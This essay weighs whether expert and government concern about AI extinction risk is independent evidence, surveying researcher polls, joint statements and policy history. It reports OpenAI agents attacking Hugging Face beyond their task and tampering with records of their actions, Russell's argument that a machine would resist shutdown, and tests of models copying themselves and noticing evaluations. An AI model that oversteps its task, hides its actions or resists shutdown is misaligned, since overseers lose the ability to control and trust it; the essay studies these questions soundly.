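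LeCun also denies that an intelligent machine would want power. In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, he argued that the human drive to dominate comes from evolution, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. Russell answered that a machine sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't fetch the coffee when it's off. Bengio similarly thinks that a wish to survive could emerge as a side effect of an innocent goal, or that someone who would welcome rule by machines could build it in on purpose.

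This is a disagreement about how trained systems behave, so evidence can help settle it. OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task when they attacked Hugging Face, and they tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. LeCun's critics can cite this as concealment that nobody ordered. His defenders can answer that the systems were badly trained and supervised and had no general will to survive, and that engineers will learn to build better ones. The attack counts somewhat against LeCun's view, but it does not show that a more capable machine would seize control.

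Hooker, who now runs an AI company, considers forecasts of doom unhelpful. She told the Post, in remarks that Reporter.gr carried, that the same forecasts have circulated for years and that much of the talk lacks precision. Hinton concedes that nobody can calculate the number, so they disagree mainly about whether offering one is useful.

Bengio tells a story about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard discussing a nuclear chain reaction in 1939. Fermi thought there was a 10% chance that one was possible, and he considered it conservative to play the possibility down. Szilard considered it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Bengio uses the story to illustrate a point he credits to Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, a research center with roots in the effective altruism movement. The point is that caution for scientists means avoiding claims they can't support,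 while caution for people making decisions means preparing for what might happen. Szilard's rule justifies some precautions against a 10% danger, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is 10%.

### What the joint statements assert

The Future of Life Institute organized the first major statement of 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* explains that the letter described an "out-of-control race" between labs but did not call for an end to all AI development. Bengio and Russell signed it, but Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the letter drew over 30,000 signatures, and that other researchers who work on AI's social risks criticized it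 for dwelling on speculative dangers and neglecting harms that the industry was already causing.

Signing this letter did not necessarily mean fearing extinction. Bengio wrote that careless or malicious people were likely to do very dangerous things with such tools in the coming years. He worried about disinformation and a few people or companies gaining too much power. He also said he probably would not have signed a year earlier. The letter supports the capability claim and a broad version of the danger claim, but does not address the priority claim or the impact claim.

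The May 2023 statement was more specific about the harm. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose funders included Open Philanthropy, published a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not.

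This sentence is the most direct support leading researchers have given to the danger claim, because it mentions extinction. But it gives no probability, date or mechanism. Bengio later wrote that extinction would be so terrible that it deserves special attention, "if only to make sure that" its probability is infinitesimal. Someone who thought the danger remote could have signed for that reason.

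The third statement is a 22-author research paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI systems may soon do most or all of the work of developing better AI. Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. If AI systems matched the best human researchers, a single company could run enough copies to have the equivalent of at least millions of those researchers. Those systems would design better successors, adding still more research labor, and years of progress might take only months.

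New discoveries usually get harder to find, so extra labor does not guarantee faster progress. The paper uses a number, $r$, to represent the returns to research effort. Progress slows if $r$ is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and speeds up if it is above 1. Estimates based on historical data from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

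Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncertain, because the data are limited and the evidence on computing power is mixed. If researchers need ever larger experiments as models grow, better software alone may not produce an explosion. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues say much less about extinction, which they mention only as the extreme outcome of losing control. They also consider sudden concentrations of power and threats that arrive faster than society can adapt.

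The paper therefore supports the capability claim most strongly. It supports the danger claim conditionally, by explaining why very fast progress would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes. It recommends that governments treat preparation as urgent, but it doesn't compare an extra dollar spent on AI risk with a dollar spent elsewhere, so it neither strengthens nor weakens the priority claim. It also doesn't assess what effective altruists achieved.

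The paper's authors come from both inside and outside effective altruism. Chan works at GovAI, and Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organization that MacAskill helped to found. Davidson also led the study that the paper cites to show that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. Barto and Hinton were well known in AI long before the movement existed. They have endorsed an argument that people close to the movement did much to develop, but in enough detail for critics to check it.

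### How many witnesses there are

The table sorts these people and documents by how much their conclusions depend on the movement. Some of the placements are debatable. Hinton and Bengio reached their conclusions about AI's capabilities more independently than their conclusions about its dangers.

| Case | Dependence on the movement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Mostly independent | He changed his estimate after comparing computers with brains |
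| Lazar | Mostly independent | He had opposed the extinction focus, and working agents shook his confidence |
| LeCun and Hooker, who dissent | Independent | Neither accepts the movement's conclusion |
| Russell | Partly dependent | He credits Bostrom but could check the argument |
| Bengio | Partly dependent | ChatGPT changed his timeline, but he drew on Russell and safety research |
| The 2026 paper | Partly dependent | Outsiders joined insiders in making a detailed argument |
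| Christiano | Dependent | He helped to develop the movement's own thinking about AI |
| The two 2023 statements | Dependent in wording | Safety nonprofits wrote them, though signers judged for themselves |

These cases are also not independent, because Bengio relied on Hinton's comparison of brains and computers, and both men were reacting to the same few language models. Their agreement is still useful evidence, but if those models are misleading, both may be wrong. It is also easy to count one person several times, as with Bengio's essays, his two signatures in 2023 and his part in the 2026 paper.

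The three Turing laureates of 2018 are a fairer small sample than any list of signatories, because the prize committee chose them for their work on neural networks, not for their views on extinction. Hinton and Bengio are now worried, and LeCun is not. With the likelihood ratios from the earlier made-up example (2 for each worried laureate and 0.75 for LeCun's lack of worry), the combined ratio is 3 if the three opinions are independent. That would raise a 10% estimate of serious danger to 25%. If Bengio's opinion adds a ratio of only 1.2 because he relied on Hinton's judgment, the estimate would rise to about 17%.

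## What surveys of AI researchers show from 2016 to 2026

Three prizewinners are a small sample, and famous researchers may not think like the rest of their field. The best record of other researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions stayed the same across the first three, so the answers can show whether opinion changed. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth, which took place in December 2024. The survey's results came out only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

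| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Gave at least 10% | Want more safety research | Even odds of human-level AI by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | – | 47% | 2061 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 48% | 69% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 38–51% | 70% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 51% | 72% | 2042 |

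Human-level AI here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The risk figures come from two kinds of question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which respondents estimated the likelihood of five long-run effects of such machines. The median answer was 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later surveys included that question and a second one about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2022 and 2023, most versions had a median of 5%. The 2024 figures come from the second question.

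### Before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and again almost a year after it. Between the two surveys, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the heads of the leading labs signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both surveys, the same as in 2016. This suggests that those events did not convince the wider field that AI was dangerous.

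Respondents in 2023 expected human-level AI 12 years sooner than respondents in 2022 had, the biggest change in the series. Some expectations had already shifted before then. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which 296 machine learning researchers gave even odds that an AI would write a bestselling novel by 2034. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had put that date at 2059.

If an estimate of the risk from AI has no deadline, it can stay the same even when researchers expect advanced AI sooner. Suppose a researcher thought in 2022 that machines would surpass people in 2059, and that there was a 5% chance they would then destroy humanity. After ChatGPT, she might expect them in 2047 and find the danger more urgent, but still put the chance at 5% because she hadn't changed her mind about what they would do. Bengio's formula covers only the next ten years, so an earlier date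 does raise his figure.

Support for safety research also grew before ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted the field to prioritize safety more, up from 47% in 2016, and the figure has hardly changed since. The survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so a researcher could support it without thinking about extinction.

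Forecasters outside AI research have also changed their estimates little. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, how likely AI is to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2.1% in a 2022 tournament and 2.4% in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

In 2023, what prominent researchers said in public seems to have changed more than what the typical researcher believed. The typical respondent in 2016 already gave a 5% chance of disaster, which weakens both the claim that experts came round to effective altruism's view after ChatGPT and the claim that donors manufactured the concern after 2023. The field of AI safety was still too small in 2016 for its money to have swayed machine learning researchers at large. Earlier influence is possible, since *Superintelligence*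 had been out for two years and the 2016 questionnaire included an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument.

The 2016 result also supports Matthews's argument from silence. Many researchers who had said nothing in public about extinction gave it a real probability when asked, so their silence was not a considered rejection. But this means that effective altruists in 2016 were not alone in thinking AI might end in disaster, and were unusual mainly in acting on that belief. The researchers also did not accept all of the movement's case. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and only 29% thought it was probably right.

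The comparison is limited because each survey reached different people, and AI Impacts drew the first two samples from two conferences and the later ones from six conferences and journals. A small rise in worry in 2023 could have gone undetected, though a shift among a large share of researchers would probably have shown up in the results.

### Did the risk really double in 2024?

The median rose to 10% in December 2024, but a small shift in opinion could have caused this. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median jumps from one round number to the next. Suppose that 48 people out of 100 say 10% or more, and the other 52 say 5% or less, with a median of 5%. If three of the 52 move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, although the other 97 people have not changed their minds.

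Something like this probably happened. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average answer to the same question was 16.2% in 2023. By 2024 it had risen only to 18.3%. Researchers may well have become more worried, but by much less than the medians suggest.

Differences in wording can produce a change as large as this one. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the surveys by pointing out that the 2023 survey used four different questions about outcomes like extinction, and that three had a median answer of 5% and one had a median of 10%. The 10% question asked about extinction or disempowerment that results from people's inability to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Yet people gave the narrower question a higher answer, perhaps because it described how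 the outcome could happen. Grace is right that every wording produces a figure well above zero, but the surveys aren't precise enough to distinguish 5% from 10%.

### Who answers, and what they disagree about

Only a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Of those whose answers it analyzed, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The share in the whole field would be about 34% if researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, and about 68% if they were half as likely. The 2023 team found that most groups it could compare had replied at similar rates, but the opinions of people who never answered are unknown. This kind of bias distorts the comparison between 2022 and 2023 less, provided that it stayed roughly constant.

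A poll at Harvard University illustrates how much self-selection can affect estimates. Before a public event on existential risk from AI, attendees answered almost the same question as the researchers in the 2023 survey, and their average estimate was 50.5%. The poll's organizers attributed the gap between the two groups partly to who had chosen to attend, and partly to the different wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

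Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller knew about this problem when they surveyed the 100 most cited people in AI for *Superintelligence*. In their letter, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reprints, they asked professors to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's book, which may have put off the skeptics he was trying to reach.

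Other biases could skew the results in different directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve and would therefore tend to give early dates. AI Impacts thinks its survey reaches too few people at frontier labs, because the labs now publish less at the conferences it samples. Those people's views may well differ from those of other researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than lab staff were. Even so, 20 of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

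AI Impacts is also close to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy has funded it. The report on its 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), thanks William MacAskill, Jaan Tallinn, and Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger and Ajeya Cotra. It also thanks people outside the movement, such as the statistician Nate Silver. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the answers. The movement is more likely to have influenced the choice of questions, which matters because researchers who have never thought about extinction will still estimate its probability if a survey asks them to.

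Researchers' estimates also vary widely around the medians. Richard Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents to the 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that outsiders have no consensus to defer to. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. Like AlgorithmWatch, they regard such figures as guesses with no tested method behind them. This is a strong objection to treating 10% as a measurement of the danger. It matters less for finding out whether researchers changed their minds, because even a guess reflects what a researcher believes.

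### What other surveys found

Researchers mention extinction much less often when they can name their own worries. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% gave existential risk as their main concern. This appears to be the survey Cian O'Donovan and colleagues ran at University College London. Its finding is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about something she thinks almost certain. AI Impacts' own 2024 survey shows a similar ordering. About 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

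In a survey for a March 2025 panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in America, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the early dates, because AI Impacts doesn't ask which methods will succeed, and a researcher who thinks the field needs a breakthrough may expect one before 2042. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the news outlet Cybernews in which 52.4% of 103 researchers still thought a breakthrough was necessary, although 22.3% thought that AGI already existed.

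Severin Field's 2025 study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, helps explain the spread of opinion. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, people who see AI as a tool that its users can control and people who see it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute had disagreed about much the same question in 2012. Only 21% of Field's experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves, as in Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments might make them worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to seek the arguments out, and a survey taken once can't separate these two explanations.

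The Forecasting Research Institute's panel conflicts most directly with AI Impacts' results. In 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The table sets their answers beside two others. The last row comes from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In late 2025, its 272 experts anonymously rated 24 risks over three rounds, reading one another's reasons between rounds.

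| Who answered | What counted as catastrophe | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| The same experts | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2030 | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2030 | 0.1% |
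| MIT's experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

A headline could call each of these figures the chance of an AI catastrophe. The answers for 2030 differ by a factor of more than 30, mostly because a $100 billion loss is far easier to cause than 800 million deaths. The gap between 10% and 5% is harder to explain. Killing a tenth of humanity should be easier than killing everyone, so the institute's question should get the higher answer. But that question has a deadline, and it excludes a future in which machines take control without killing many people. Someone who thinks such a takeover is the most likely disaster could consistently give both answers.

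The institute also surveys a different mix of experts, including economists and policy researchers, whereas AI Impacts surveys people who have published technical papers. The choice of experts can affect the results more than the passage of time does. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the same risk at 12% by 2100, more than double the 2026 figure. About four in ten of that tournament's experts, across all its subjects, had been to an effective altruism meetup. The lower 2026 figure may simply reflect a different choice of experts, so it isn't good evidence that experts became less worried after ChatGPT.

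The two groups also disagree about dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute asked when AI would outperform skilled professionals in every non-physical occupation. Its date is eight years later than the one in AI Impacts' survey, even though its question leaves out physical work and was asked more than a year later. The word "occupation" seems to make people cautious. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over all occupations, rather than all tasks, the date for even odds was 2098 instead of 2042. AI Impacts says it doesn't fully understand why.

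### What "mainstream expert concern" can mean

Most AI researchers do not expect a catastrophe, and many expect AI to do good. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But most researchers also believe that disaster is possible and that safety deserves more work. Mainstream expert concern in this sense does exist, and it predates ChatGPT. It is evidence against the claim that the danger is a fringe fantasy, but it is much milder than the concern among leading figures in AI safety. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in that field gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

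Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should progress. When asked in December 2024 which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%.

Opinion may have changed more since then. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed, and 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey, possibly the Cybernews poll, wanted frontier development slowed or stopped. A poll of 103 people who chose to answer can't establish a trend, and it asked a different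 question from AI Impacts. But AI Impacts has published nothing on what researchers have thought since December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the wider field has come to share the movement's view of the danger, it probably did so in 2026, in response to what AI systems did.

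## How extinction risk reached governments

Governments changed their position much faster than AI researchers did. The typical researcher's estimate of the danger did not change from 2022 to 2023, but in 2023 Britain set up a team to study the most capable AI models, hosted an international summit on their dangers, and got China and the United States to sign a joint declaration. These events are evidence of danger only to the extent that governments examined the danger themselves, which depends on what they endorsed and who advised them.

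### What governments endorsed in 2023

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They did not mention extinction or estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They also called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important".

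The signatories promised to cooperate on research, develop policies that could differ from country to country, and meet again, but none accepted a legal duty. Like the 2023 statement on extinction, the declaration was open to people who thought a catastrophe very unlikely, so it supports only a broad version of the danger claim. Before the summit, Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that British strategy was "primarily concerned with existential risks". The forum post that quotes him, *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, complains instead that officials hardly mentioned such risks, and the wording of the declaration fits that complaint better.

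Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government how they were training their most powerful models and how those models performed in safety tests. The order listed evading human control through deception as one dangerous ability. But American officials used the movement's vocabulary loosely. In a hostile letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Vice President Kamala Harris had named disinformation as one of the greatest threats to democracy while discussing "existential threats" at Bletchley.

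Both governments also set up institutes to test AI models. The British one grew out of a taskforce that began with £100 million and was patterned on the country's Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, lists the new institute's functions as testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research and sharing information. The government wanted the tests ready for the models that companies would release in 2024. This spending is better evidence that ministers took the danger seriously than the declaration is, but they may have done so on the advice of people who were already worried.

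### Politico's investigations

In late 2023 Politico published several investigations of how people with ties to effective altruism had come to advise both governments. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the one from October, which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was leading Congress's inquiry into AI regulation, and his three main lieutenants each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI.

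The salaries and placements are well documented. Critics inferred that the fellows were turning Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now. Lazzaro names no bill that a fellow changed in this way, and exaggerates in describing the influence as covert. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the fellowship, published profiles of its fellows.

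Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied to the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that fellows receive about ten weeks of part-time training, and that they and the host offices then choose each other and decide what the fellows will work on. Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Some of its fellows audited AI tools for fairness, and one helped run the government's free Covid test program.

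Zwetsloot also said that Open Philanthropy, which had paid almost $3 million for the 2022 fellows, was meant to become one of several funders. But the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Horizon depended heavily on donors who were worried about AI, even if it never told fellows what to think.

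The Examiner found that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and that some fellows had publicly criticized apocalyptic arguments about AI. It also suggested that fellows had advanced the movement's goals. For example, Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many effective altruists want to restrict chip exports to China, but so do national security hawks, and Banks could easily have introduced the bill without a fellow.

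The evidence about Biden's executive order is stronger. In his letter, Cruz cites a December 2023 Politico report that staff at the think tank RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on the safety of powerful models. A RAND spokesperson said that RAND had only given initial recommendations on some provisions. Cruz points out that the final order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress that September. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million that year for work on subjects including the potential risks of advanced AI, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been one of the trustees who oversee Anthropic.

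Cruz goes much further, treating the order as part of a plan to censor Americans. He calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, though its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who has also invested in Anthropic. Neither mistake affects the evidence about the drafts. If RAND wrote much of the section on powerful models, that section is poor evidence that the White House examined the danger independently.

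In London, Politico reported on what its headline called the "Silicon Valley doomers" shaping Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's plans. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the journalism nonprofit The Citizens published in Byline Times, examined individual members of the taskforce. Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and was living with its executive director, Karnofsky, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano then worked. David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from organizations linked to effective altruism, probably mostly for research, and had helped Yoshua Bengio's institute, Mila, get a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The government department responsible for the taskforce did not respond to the reporters' questions about conflicts of interest.

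Because of these ties, the taskforce's advice was not independent of the movement, but they don't show that donors' money determined its conclusions. The same article reports that Mila had received $10 million from Google since 2016, about four times as much as the Open Philanthropy grant. Google has an interest in light regulation, so anyone judging Bengio by his institute's funders would expect him to be calm about AI.

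Britain also had few other experts to choose from. The taskforce's progress report quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as saying that nobody in government understood the technology well enough to get it right. The taskforce set out to prove him wrong by hiring experts. Computer Weekly reported that some of its recruits had worked at Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Others came from Redwood Research, Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley or the Center for AI Safety, all of which have received money from Open Philanthropy. The movement's donors funded so much of the field that a minister looking for people who had studied the danger would probably have hired some of their grantees. The taskforce could therefore have ended up repeating what the field already believed without any improper influence.

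Most countries that signed at Bletchley had no such advisers, and China did not take its view of AI from Horizon fellows. Their agreement is therefore more independent of effective altruism, but they agreed only to a vague declaration that required little of them. Britain and America, the two governments that set up testing institutes that autumn, also had the best-documented ties to the movement.

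The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that, before the summit, the government had dismissed eight experts who were once expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms. Critics of Britain's priorities complained about this too. It fits the charge that a focus on extinction was crowding out attention to present harms, but the timing does not prove that this focus caused the dismissals.

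### The endorsement is withdrawn and partly restored

Donald Trump canceled Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. The next month, France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley and called it the AI Action Summit. The emphasis had moved from safety to investment, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

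Fortune (2025) reported fears that month of deep cuts at the American AI Safety Institute. Its defenders included Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who said closing it would do nothing to make American companies more competitive. The institute survived, but in June the administration took "safety" out of its name. Britain had already renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February. The British change was less of a retreat than it appeared, because ministers said the institute would stop working on bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

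That August, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that the predictions of doom had been wrong. He argued that they depended on one model improving itself and leaving its rivals behind, but the leading models were performing about equally well. This is a good argument against the sudden runaway that Yudkowsky feared and Karnofsky doubted in 2012, but a danger that several companies' models share could be just as serious.

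Officials began paying attention again in 2026. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) notes that Trump introduced his own AI rules in June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't be the only reason for the renewed attention. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for closer government oversight. Trump responded on September 14 that the danger was invented. He called himself the "Hoax Buster", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), and mocked the idea that robots would march into cities and get rid of everyone.

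Trump's stated reasons had little to do with how AI systems behave. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) describes a call he made the same day to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. Trump told him that critics of AI might be helping China. Shares in AI companies had fallen around the world that day. Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026) reprints a post from a week later, in which he called fear of AI more of a hoax than climate change. But he also promised to be careful, and said the Justice Department and the police would "rein things in if we have to".

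On September 29, fifteen days after his first "hoax" post, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, though MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Their agreement doesn't show that either government expects extinction, because rivals have good reasons to talk about a technology that could cause an accident between them.

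On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force has 120 days to make recommendations. Its charter proposes studying whether the law should require AI labs to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the plan lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

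Clayton's public examples are much less dramatic than extinction. He told an interviewer that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and he discussed a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. An official can want rules for such incidents and still think the extinction scenario is absurd. The accord and the task force don't show that the administration has adopted the movement's view, and Trump has not taken back the word "hoax".

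### What a government's position is worth

Anyone who counted the US government's endorsement in 2023 as support for effective altruists should have counted its withdrawal in 2025 against them. Otherwise, the government's position could only ever make that person more confident. There is some reason to give the endorsement more weight, because officials studied the danger in 2023, whereas the reversal followed an election. But those officials relied heavily on people who were already worried, and they served a president whose party was more willing to regulate companies.

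Both moves were weak evidence, because they depended much more on who was in office than on what AI was doing. Suppose, for illustration, that a president from one party has an 80% chance of endorsing the concern if the danger is real and a 70% chance if it is not. For the other party's president, the chances are 20% and 15%. The first president's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.14, and the second's refusal has a ratio of about 0.94. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should go up to about 11.3% after the endorsement and down to about 10.7% after the refusal.

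A government's position is more informative when it goes against the government's interests or stated beliefs. The Trump administration wants AI to grow quickly, so its interest in mandatory incident reports is some evidence that officials now find the incidents serious. But the administration may also be responding to voters, since the midterms were less than two months away and Townhall cites a September Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

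### What governments found for themselves

Test results depend less on politics, because a researcher who already fears AI can choose which abilities to test but can't make a model pass. Britain's institute reported in December 2025 that AI models were completing about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It had also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time in simplified tests of some skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet.

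The first two results support the capability claim and show that criminals could misuse the models. The third is closer to the movement's main worry about control, but the institute added that such copying was unlikely to succeed in the real world and that no model had tried it without instructions. Staff who only wanted to frighten people would probably have left out those qualifications. Outsiders still have to trust the institute to some extent, because it tests some models before release and few others can repeat its work.

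The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research, so it is weaker evidence than new tests. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026. Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries and several international organizations name people to an advisory panel. Britain's institute, which grew out of the taskforce Bengio had advised, provides the secretariat. Because of these ties, the institute and the report shouldn't be counted as two separate judgments.

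The 2026 edition found that experts still disagreed widely about how likely people were to lose control of AI. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause such a disaster but were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own. It also found that models had become more likely to notice when they were being tested, which makes a reassuring test result less trustworthy. This is a cautious version of the claim that AI is dangerous, and it gives no probability of extinction. The edition predates the attack on Hugging Face by five months, so it does not take that attack into account.

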